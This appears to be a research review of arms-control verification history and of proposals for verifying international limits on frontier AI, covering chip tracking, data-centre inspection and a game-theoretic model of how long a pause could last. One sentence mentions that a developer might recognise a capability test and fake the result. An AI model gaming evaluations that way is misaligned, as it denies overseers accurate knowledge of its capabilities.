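A's spies and satellites may be good enough to achieve this. Suppose, though, that they would catch B only 30 per cent of the time. Inspectors could raise t, but while looking for the banned weapon they might also learn where B keeps its command posts or how few spare parts it has. If every ten percentage points of extra detection add 0.02 to what A could get by turning on B, a deal is still possible at t = 0.8. A could then get 0.6 by breaking the deal, so it would accept a deal that leaves B up to 0.4, and B needs only 0.38.

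If every ten points of detection add 0.04 to A's demand instead, no level of inspection works. At t = 0.8, A would want 0.7 and B would still need 0.38, for a total of 1.08, which is more than the whole they have to divide. With perfect detection, A would want 0.78 and B would need 0.3, so the total would still be 1.08. Both states would prefer a deal to the arms race, but B can't trust A not to exploit what A's inspectors learn.

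If inspections revealed cheating and nothing else, a deal would be possible however tempting the weapon was. B would be certain to be caught if it cheated, and would be left with 0.3 regardless of what it could have gained by cheating in secret. A neutral inspector could come close to this by reporting only whether B was complying, if both sides trusted it to be honest and to keep spies out.

### Iraq and the years between the world wars

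After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the premises of his Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work and the office was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, but Saddam also lived in the palaces and relied on the office to protect his life. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

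In captured recordings, Saddam Hussein and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the weapons inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of the inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons. They had some reason to, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The evidence that Iraq would have accepted inspection is stronger than the evidence that this would have prevented the war. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into a palace, yet the United States invaded four months later, before they had finished. Even a clean report might not have satisfied the US government, because it wanted Saddam removed from power.

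Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the powers could rely on spies and newspapers to check compliance with the Washington and London naval treaties. Factories that made airliners could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could have kept track of what they built. France wanted such inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have found its stocks of war material dangerously low, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. Japan and Germany abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s after their politics changed, although battleships were as easy to count as before.

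Coe and Vaynman studied arms races that account for about 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. But they show only that the trade-off blocked some negotiations during these races, so the share of spending it explains could be much less than 40 per cent.

### Weapons that look like civilian technology

Almost all military technology is dual use, meaning that it also has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argue that two features determine how much this hinders arms control. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. Inspectors have to look more closely when it is low. The second is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The higher it is, the more a close inspection reveals about a state's other activities. Low distinguishability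 combined with high integration creates what they call a "dead zone" for agreements.

The table gives their ratings for four technologies. They did not rate AI, so its row is an estimate.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Low | Low | Low | Treaty with inspections |
| Chemical | Low | Low | High | Treaty with inspections |
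| Biological, since 1953 | Low | Low | High | Treaty without inspections |
| Cyber | Low | High | High | None |
| AI | Low | High and rising | High | No binding limits |

A centrifuge that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. But few countries have enrichment plants, and inspectors who visit them learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Chemical and biological weapons belong to small specialised units, but the industries that could make them also supply farms and hospitals everywhere. A program that tests a company's cyber defences can also break into someone else's network, and an inspector who examined it would learn which flaws it exploits.

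AI is hard to limit for the same reasons as cyber tools. A model that finds flaws in software can help to repair or attack it, and its owner can switch between the two immediately. The data centre that runs the model may also hold trade secrets, customers' records and military projects. Fewer organisations can train frontier AI, because training takes very large and expensive data centres. A limit on training might therefore resemble a limit on enriching uranium, if governments could check what the computers were doing without copying what was on them.

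Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 technologies, some in more than one period, which gave 29 cases. They rated the cases themselves, judging that 23 strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Only five of the 29 cases fall in the dead zone.

### Nuclear inspections

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they may develop nuclear energy, and all members promise to pursue disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seal containers, install cameras and measure the uranium and plutonium that members declare.

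A state could originally evade IAEA inspections by not declaring a nuclear plant. Iraq did so in the 1980s, and some of its secret work took place at a site that inspectors visited regularly. The IAEA responded with an additional protocol, which lets inspectors take samples in more places and ask to visit undeclared sites. Many members have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

In 1992, samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency showed that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had admitted. North Korea refused further access, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had caught the cheating, but other governments were not willing to fight a war to stop it. This failure differs from the one in the model, which assumes that detection always brings punishment.

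Iran concealed an enrichment plant until 2002. Its 2015 nuclear deal added close monitoring of its reactors and centrifuges but not, as Coe and Vaynman point out, of its military bases. Inspectors at the bases might have found banned work on explosives, but the United States could also have used what they learned to choose targets. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the bombing of June 2025.

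North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Most members either do not want nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's, and they benefit when their neighbours also forgo them. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. The treaty is only one of the reasons the number is so much lower.

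### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors checked their destruction until the United States, the last member to finish, destroyed its remaining stocks in 2023. Inspectors also visit civilian factories. A member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, although the host may cover equipment or switch off computers to protect unrelated secrets. These protections reduce the trade-off between checking compliance and keeping secrets, but by 2025 no member had demanded such an inspection.

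Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. It surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some, and its forces went on using sarin and chlorine. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its stockpile, but the next year Britain accused it of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent. Neither country left the convention. Leaving would have looked like a confession, and non-members face restrictions on buying some industrial chemicals. Most other states gave up little by joining, because masks and suits protect trained troops fairly well.

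The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing and keeping germs or toxins for hostile use, but it has no inspectors. A country that has joined and suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. The Soviet Union had no reason to leave a treaty that it could violate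 in secret while its rivals complied. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed.

Negotiators spent the 1990s on a plan for inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would endanger commercial and biodefence secrets without reliably catching cheats. US relations with Russia were fairly good at the time, so hostility between the two countries does not explain the failure well.

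Vaynman and Volpe's ratings do not fully explain it either, since chemical and biological weapons get the same scores. The difference may lie in the quantities needed. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, whereas a laboratory can keep a few vials of bacteria and grow more when needed. The bacteria are therefore much harder to find, even though both weapons are rated "low".

### Missiles counted from space

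In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, with inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. Eight years later the two governments limited missile launchers in SALT I without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to changes that made Soviet missiles easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1962 American analysts reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites. By 1971 analysts could easily tell the two programmes apart, because the missiles had moved into silos and the space rockets had grown larger. The satellites improved in the same years, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much each change contributed.

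In 1983 American satellites detected a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The United States stayed in the treaty until 2002, when it withdrew to build missile defences.

In the 1980s, the superpowers discussed smaller mobile missiles that satellites could not reliably track. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, then decided that it could not accept them in its own factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 instead let each side station inspectors at one factory in the other's territory, where a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had also concluded that the Soviet military objected to inspections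 mainly to hide its own waste and incompetence.

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019, partly because it did not bind China.

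### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, which also ended data exchanges. Both governments said they were still observing the limits (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026).

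New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Trump ignored the offer and asked for a better treaty that included China. In August, Kommersant reported that Washington had declined to hold talks (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

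No binding limits have replaced New START. The Korea Times reports that the three leaders who met in Shenzhen in November announced no plans for arms-control talks. China, with more than 600 warheads, wants the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals of over 5,000 each before it accepts limits, according to Kang.

The NPT remains in force, but its 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so after 2015 and 2022. Even a diluted draft failed to win the required unanimous support. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail* lists what negotiators had removed, including a reference to Iran's non-compliance, concern about North Korea and a direct call for talks on a successor to New START. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the failure to a deadlock over Iran. *The fault lines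 that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

### Technology or hostility

Some American strategists think that the design of inspections is secondary to politics. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) cites Colin Gray's book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* for the argument that hostile governments will not limit the weapons they need for their political goals, and that Washington overlooks violations to keep agreements alive. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) also starts with politics, asking why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce a deal.

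In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union managed to limit a weapon that was easy to recognise but not one that looked civilian, which suggests that hostility does not fully explain why rivals rarely agree to limit weapons. That June they signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles, while their talks on banning anti-satellite weapons were stalling. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also damage one. The United States refused to include a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way to prove that it was harmless.

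Shared danger led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate, for example after the Cuban missile crisis. But Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that they also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. A weaker state may see arms limits as a way to keep it weak.

New START's end fits the political explanation better, because the missiles and bombers it limited were as easy to recognise in 2026 as in 2010. But hostility had also made the trade-off worse. When Putin suspended the treaty, he said Russia could not admit American inspectors while the West sought its defeat in Ukraine, and he accused NATO of helping Ukraine strike Russian bomber bases with drones. What inspectors learn at a bomber base has more military value when their government is arming a country that attacks the base. Worse relations could therefore raise A's gain in the example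 from 0.02 to 0.04 and rule out a deal that used to work.

Each government also seeks an advantage from the terms. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) includes advantage, disarmament and stability among the legitimate reasons to negotiate. The United States wants limits on China, while Russia wants them on Britain and France. Better inspection cannot settle these disagreements. If the United States insisted on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on as many as the United States, no treaty could satisfy both unless China had none.

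## Checking compliance with limits on AI development

Governments that agreed to limit AI would have to check that everyone complied, a process arms-control experts call verification. No binding limit exists yet, so the evidence about how to check one comes from engineering studies, small pilot projects and mathematical models.

### What governments could limit

The best-known proposals limit training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Training with very large amounts of compute requires thousands of chips for months, a large building and as much electricity as a town. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, one of which Koopmanschap had helped to write. Only four set a ceiling on training compute, and the ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, a factor of 1,000.

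A limit on chip ownership applies before anyone trains an AI model, and producing, selling and shipping chips leaves records. Under the strictest of the eight proposals, inspectors would monitor any site with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips.

AI research leaves few traces beyond code, notes and the people who wrote them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Deployment is public when a company sells a model to millions of customers, and outsiders can test the product, though a dishonest developer might recognise a test and fake the result. A government can also use a model in secret, for example for cyberattacks.

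*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that owners truthfully declare what their large data centres do and that this work is allowed. They must also confirm that nobody is doing large-scale work without declaring it. A cheat will choose whichever violation inspectors are least likely to find. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of exposing a false declaration but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the cheat will hide a data centre.

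Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so governments could combine several. Three methods that each had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation would together have a 78 per cent chance if they failed independently. But a corrupt official who controlled access to a site might defeat all three.

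In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use. The table groups the main methods and draws on his ratings, and on judgments by Baker and colleagues and by Scher for methods he did not rate.

| Method | What it measures | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade data and chip registries | Where chips go after they leave the factory | Trade data usable; registries need engineering but no new science |
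| Satellites and power records | Cooling equipment, heat, electricity use | Usable for large sites |
| On-site inspection | Number of chips, cabling, seals | Usable |
| Features inside chips | Calculations performed, software in use | Under development |
| Devices beside chips | Data passing between chips, power use | Under development |
| Proofs about training runs | Whether a declared run produced the declared model | Under development |
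| Chips that need several governments' approval | Whether all of them have authorised a run | Speculative |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Usable |

### Finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced ones, and only three firms make the special memory they need. A registry would give each chip a number and record its journey from the factory to a data centre. Smugglers would try to divert chips on the way, send them through a third country or report working chips as destroyed.

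A chip can also help prove its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Someone trying to cheat would try to have another device reply in the chip's place.

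Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI also located the data centres that hold 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. A government could hide some of these before an agreement took effect.

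Satellites can find data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled machinery, which looks out of place beside a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Power records show which customers use electricity at a constant rate day and night, as data centres do, but cryptocurrency mines and smelters have the same pattern.

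Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as limits tighten, the first part of verification to fail would be finding hidden chips. They think a site with 10,000 H100s is mostly detectable if its owner does not try to hide it. If the owner does try, they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. These estimates rest on little public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

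A government that can hide 10,000 chips at such a site could break the two lower ceilings easily, but not the two higher ones. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a plausible rate for an H100 during training, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ calculations in three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but would need eight years to reach 10²⁷.

### Checking what known data centres do

Inspectors can count chips, check seals and install cameras. The United States has stationed inspectors full-time at its nuclear power plants since 1978, and Scher suggests this as a model for AI companies. But an inspector cannot tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it, so a cheater could hide a forbidden job among permitted ones. Inspectors can easily tell whether chips are switched off, so a complete halt is easier to check than a partial limit.

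Security features in chips could help verify compliance. Secure boot, a common feature, stops a chip from running software that the chip's maker has not approved. Some newer chips also offer Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program without showing each other their data. An inspector could use this to test a model and learn only whether the model passed. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot project with the developer Anthropic.

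A treaty would need these features to work across thousands of linked chips and to resist tampering by a government that owns the chips. There is no working prototype of a tamper-resistant counter of each chip's calculations, which would directly check compliance with a compute ceiling. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to contain them.

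A government could open a chip and alter its circuits, but it would have to do this to thousands of chips, one at a time. Ansari worries more about a flaw planted at the factory, which would affect every chip. He argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

Devices beside the chips can be added to existing data centres, and both governments could examine them before installation. For example, inspectors could use a site's power consumption to estimate how much its chips calculated, then compare the total with the work that the owner declared. An owner could cheat by exaggerating how much computing the declared work required, or by hiding a small job within the margin of error. At a site with 100,000 chips, an error of 5 per cent could hide the work of 5,000. In three months, those 5,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵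 calculations, enough to exceed two of the four proposed ceilings.

A developer could also prove how it trained a model. During training, it would save a copy of the model at regular intervals and record the data it used in between. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations on computers that both sides trust and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. If the developer had falsified 20 of 1,000 intervals, repeating 50 would give inspectors about a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one, and repeating 200 would give them about a 99 per cent chance. A developer might still cheat by inventing code and data that pass this test but differ from what it really used, or by not declaring the training run. Researchers have not yet produced a provably secure version that works at the scale of frontier AI.

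Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic than Ansari about known data centres. They expect inspectors to be able to control these sites under any ceiling, because inspectors can have the power cut if they have doubts. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature, and expects them to take six to eight years or more. Both could be right about different agreements. Governments that want a pause can accept such a shutdown, but those that want to keep selling AI services from the same sites need the tools Ansari describes.

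Cheating on limits to AI development may become easier over time. In Ansari's pessimistic case, new factories and new ways of training AI have weakened control over chips by about 2032, before some of the tools for checking compliance are ready. But Koopmanschap and Barten think chip production is unlikely to spread to many more companies in the coming years.

### People who know

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. Governments could offer informants money, and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. If 100 people know about a secret AI project and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent. With ten people, the chance is 18 per cent.

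Anyone running a secret project in breach of the limits would therefore keep the team small, choose loyal people and threaten their families. A police state can keep even a large project secret, as the Soviet Union did for years with its biological weapons programme. Lie detectors would be of little help at present, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. AI may also make secrets easier to keep because, as Scher points out, a covert project will need chips but few human experts once AI systems can do most of the research.

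### Research that needs few chips

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer calculations, so a fixed limit on calculations gradually becomes less effective. If improvements halved the number needed every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations today would take about 3 × 10²³ in five years, which the 100 chips in a shipping container could perform in three months. A developer can also train a powerful model in secret and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the limit.

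A ban on some kinds of research might slow this down, but such research can be very hard to detect. Scher cites a study which found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to come up with about half of the new algorithms used in two advanced models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need many more chips to find out which of its ideas are useful. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors, probably using AI software, review the code of training runs at monitored data centres for new methods. The team could still invent an algorithm but could not use it openly on the largest machines. Inspectors could also test models for improvements that their owners cannot explain. Neither check would stop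 a government that had hidden a large data centre as well as the research.

Scher guesses that making such research illegal would reduce the effort devoted to it by 90 to 99 per cent, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate is probably most realistic for companies and universities, which usually obey the law, and least realistic for a secret government project.

Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on compute can work indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences for when many more people can build similar ones. Governments could gain more time by also limiting chip production, though at a high cost. Ansari expects that regulators will have to keep adjusting compute limits and eventually supplement them with tests of what models can do.

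### How long a pause could last

Even if neither side cheats, an agreement that works at first can stop working later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a preprint by an economist, models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower. It calculates how much time each would have to respond to a breakout, a secret or sudden move past the agreed limit.

The follower has two sources of progress. Its own research closes an amount r of the capability gap each month, and what it learns from the leader closes a share k of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops when the gap is G, the follower catches up after

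T = (1/k) ln(1 + kG/r)

months. Take G = 1, r = 0.034 and k = 0.133. The follower begins by closing about 0.167 of the gap a month, which would bring it level in six months if it could keep up that speed. But it has less to learn as it gets closer. With half the gap left it closes only 0.1 a month, and by the end it depends almost entirely on its own research. It needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader's six-month lead lasts twice as long as it seems to.

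Nobody has measured r or k. The values here reproduce a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both of which Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his full model, research also speeds up as AI improves, and the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader.

Gan then asks when both governments would accept a pause and keep to it. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A government that breaks the pause gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time. If the other discovers the violation in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. A government that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it is not discovered in time and loses 1.5 if it is, so cheating does not raise its expected payoff if the chance of timely discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

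Suppose that monitoring discovers a breakout at an average rate of m per month, and that the other side has w months to respond. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 per cent when mw is about 0.383. Monitoring costs each government 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 that it gains from a pause compared with a race. Both conditions can hold only if

0.383/w ≤ 1.5/27,

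which means that w must be at least 6.9 months.

During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later in the pause can therefore do research faster. The capability gap stays the same, but there is less time to respond, so the governments need to discover cheating more frequently and spend more on monitoring.

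| Months into the pause | Months to respond | Cost of monitoring | Value of the pause after this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The time to respond falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the pause is worth less to each government than a race, which is worth 1. The example assumes a planned 36-month pause, an immediate restart after a discovery, and a fixed 12 months for the follower to respond if the leader cheats. It also assumes that inspectors never report a violation that did not happen.

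If monitoring cost half as much, the governments could afford twice as many discoveries, so 3.4 months to respond would be enough and cooperation would hold through month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned pause would remain for a breakout to succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much as in the example, the governments would need 13.8 months to respond from the start and could never agree.

A rival with resources similar to the leader's would catch up sooner. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so a pause would be possible at half the original monitoring cost but not at the full cost. The model also supports limiting chip production, because the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months if neither side installed new chips during the pause.

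Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast. That cost includes only the resources that monitoring uses, not the transparency–security trade-off. He also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, but in his simulation a leader that waits until the planned end of the pause and then restarts still reaches the most advanced AI first.

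The threat to restart may not be believable either. The payoffs are based on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, but Gan's simulation of a race gives 80 per cent. At that level, a leader that discovered cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race, so the follower would have no reason to fear discovery. Safety research during the pause would gradually make a race less dangerous. Cooperation would then be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

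### Whether cheating would come to light in time

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, makes what Ansari calls the strongest sceptical argument. Mueller regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing, which governments could control only by controlling all the world's computers. New training methods support his view, since start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using computers on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. If such methods reach the scale of frontier AI, satellites may have no large building to detect. Ansari thinks this could happen within a decade, though it is unclear whether dispersed training can keep up with the most advanced systems.

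Supporters of verification reply that inspectors need to catch only the important violations, early enough for a response. American officials reasoned this way in 1989 when they assessed how to verify START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. They asked separately whether they could collect the information, whether any cheating would matter strategically and whether they would have time for countermeasures. Gan likewise finds that a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery can be enough to deter cheating, although a government that did cheat would escape timely discovery about two times in three.

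Checking compliance works less well if a small secret project could change the balance. In Gan's model, the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow, but it catches up in a year because it learns so much from the leader. If the leader had a million chips, the follower would need only 17,000, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site of that size. The project would have to keep its staff, suppliers and electricity use secret for a year. Spies and informants might well have a one-in-three chance of exposing it, but nobody has measured that chance.

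Evidence of cheating is also likely to be ambiguous, for example an odd power reading or one defector's account. A government that restarted its programme on such evidence might end an agreement that the other side was keeping. Baker and colleagues suggest that the government first ask for an explanation, then demand a closer inspection or a temporary shutdown of particular chips. If these steps delayed the restart by two months, cooperation in Gan's example would hold only through month 10.9.

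## How a leading power could make its promises believable

If governments never agree to limit AI, or if an agreement collapses, one of them may pull far ahead. Its rivals might then consider a preventive war, unless they believed the leader's promise to leave them alone. The leader would have to convince them before it had the power to break that promise.

### Binding after victory

The nearest historical parallel is a state that has just won a great war. Ikenberry (2000) argues in *After Victory* that such a state can use its new power to dominate the others, abandon them, or try to build a lasting order that they accept. They will accept it only if they stop fearing domination and abandonment, so the winner joins institutions that restrict its own conduct as well as theirs. It gives up some immediate gains in return for favourable rules that may outlast its lead. Weaker states agree because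 they no longer risk losing everything in a single dispute.

Ikenberry expects this bargain to work best when the winner is far ahead and the states are democracies, because outsiders can watch a democracy make decisions and try to influence them. In 1815 Britain's allies discussed a general guarantee of security, but autocracies could not make binding commitments, and Tsar Alexander of Russia ran a highly personal foreign policy. In 1919 a bargain was possible, but President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and poor use of American power helped prevent it. The United States went furthest after 1945. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, NATO and a security treaty with Japan.

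The Cold War gave these allies another reason to cooperate, as Ikenberry acknowledges, so the years after it are a better test. NATO survived the loss of its enemy, and the allies did not combine against the United States. Ikenberry also thinks that Western institutions helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept a united Germany inside NATO by making the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. But Moscow had other reasons to accept, since West Germany paid billions of marks towards the withdrawal of Soviet troops, and the treaty on unification barred Germany from having nuclear weapons and limited its forces to 370,000.

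Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubted that such institutions limit the strongest state. Glaser (2019) develops the objection, arguing that breaking an agreement damages a state's reputation, but that the gain outweighs the damage when the stakes are high enough, and that governments give less weight to later costs. Weak states most need protection when the stakes are this high. Schweller's examples include Washington's refusal to support Britain and France in the Suez crisis of 1956 and President Nixon's opening to China without consulting Japan. Glaser grants that neither example bears on the core of Ikenberry's argument, which concerns protection from the dominant state.

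He finds better evidence in the treatment of West Germany. British and French leaders did not believe that a purely European institution could restrain West Germany once it had recovered, so they wanted American power on the continent. They were not very worried about the United States, partly because it was a democracy and partly because it had long been reluctant to get involved in Europe's security.

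Glaser also points out that the postwar institutions tied the United States to its friends. The Soviet Union was outside NATO, and China is now a target of the American alliances in Asia. Ikenberry's history therefore offers little guidance on how the United States could reassure China, apart from the disputed case of German unification.

### Promises that have to survive the shift

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They call an attack on a country's survival "trampling". They argue that restraint would serve American interests because a war with a country of similar strength would do the United States great harm even if it won.

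A cost that makes a promise believable today might seem trivial after a large shift in power. Losing a trillion dollars would alarm an American government now, but perhaps not one whose economy AI had multiplied. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or the same leaders become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. This is the type shift problem. In 1994, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but 20 years later, under a different president, Russia seized Crimea.

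The paper's appendices describe both problems with algebra, but a numerical example makes them easier to compare. Suppose that the leader and its rival would each lose 10 in a preventive war, and that the rival would lose 100 if the leader trampled it. An aggressive leader would gain 60 by trampling the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. If neither attacks, both get 0.

Suppose the rival believes that the leader is restrained today but will become aggressive with probability p before it gains the advantage. If the rival waits, it loses 100p on average, compared with 10 if it attacks now, so it waits only if p is at most 0.1. A 3 per cent chance of such a change each year would push p above 0.1 in the fourth year.

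Real rivals would be less certain that the advantage was coming. A rival that put the chance of the advantage at 40 per cent would wait as long as p was at most 0.25. Patell and Guest add that a rival which expected to catch up would need the promise to last only until then. They think restraint would be very hard to demonstrate to a government that was certain of American dominance and hostility, but more feasible to demonstrate to one that had realistic doubts about both.

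### Costs that persuade and costs that do not

A costly signal can work by revealing a government's intentions or by changing what it will later want to do. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the state pays | Whether restraint avoids or recovers the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
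| Sunk cost | Now | No | Money spent to show good faith |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Upkeep of a foreign base |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes | A deposit returned for good conduct |

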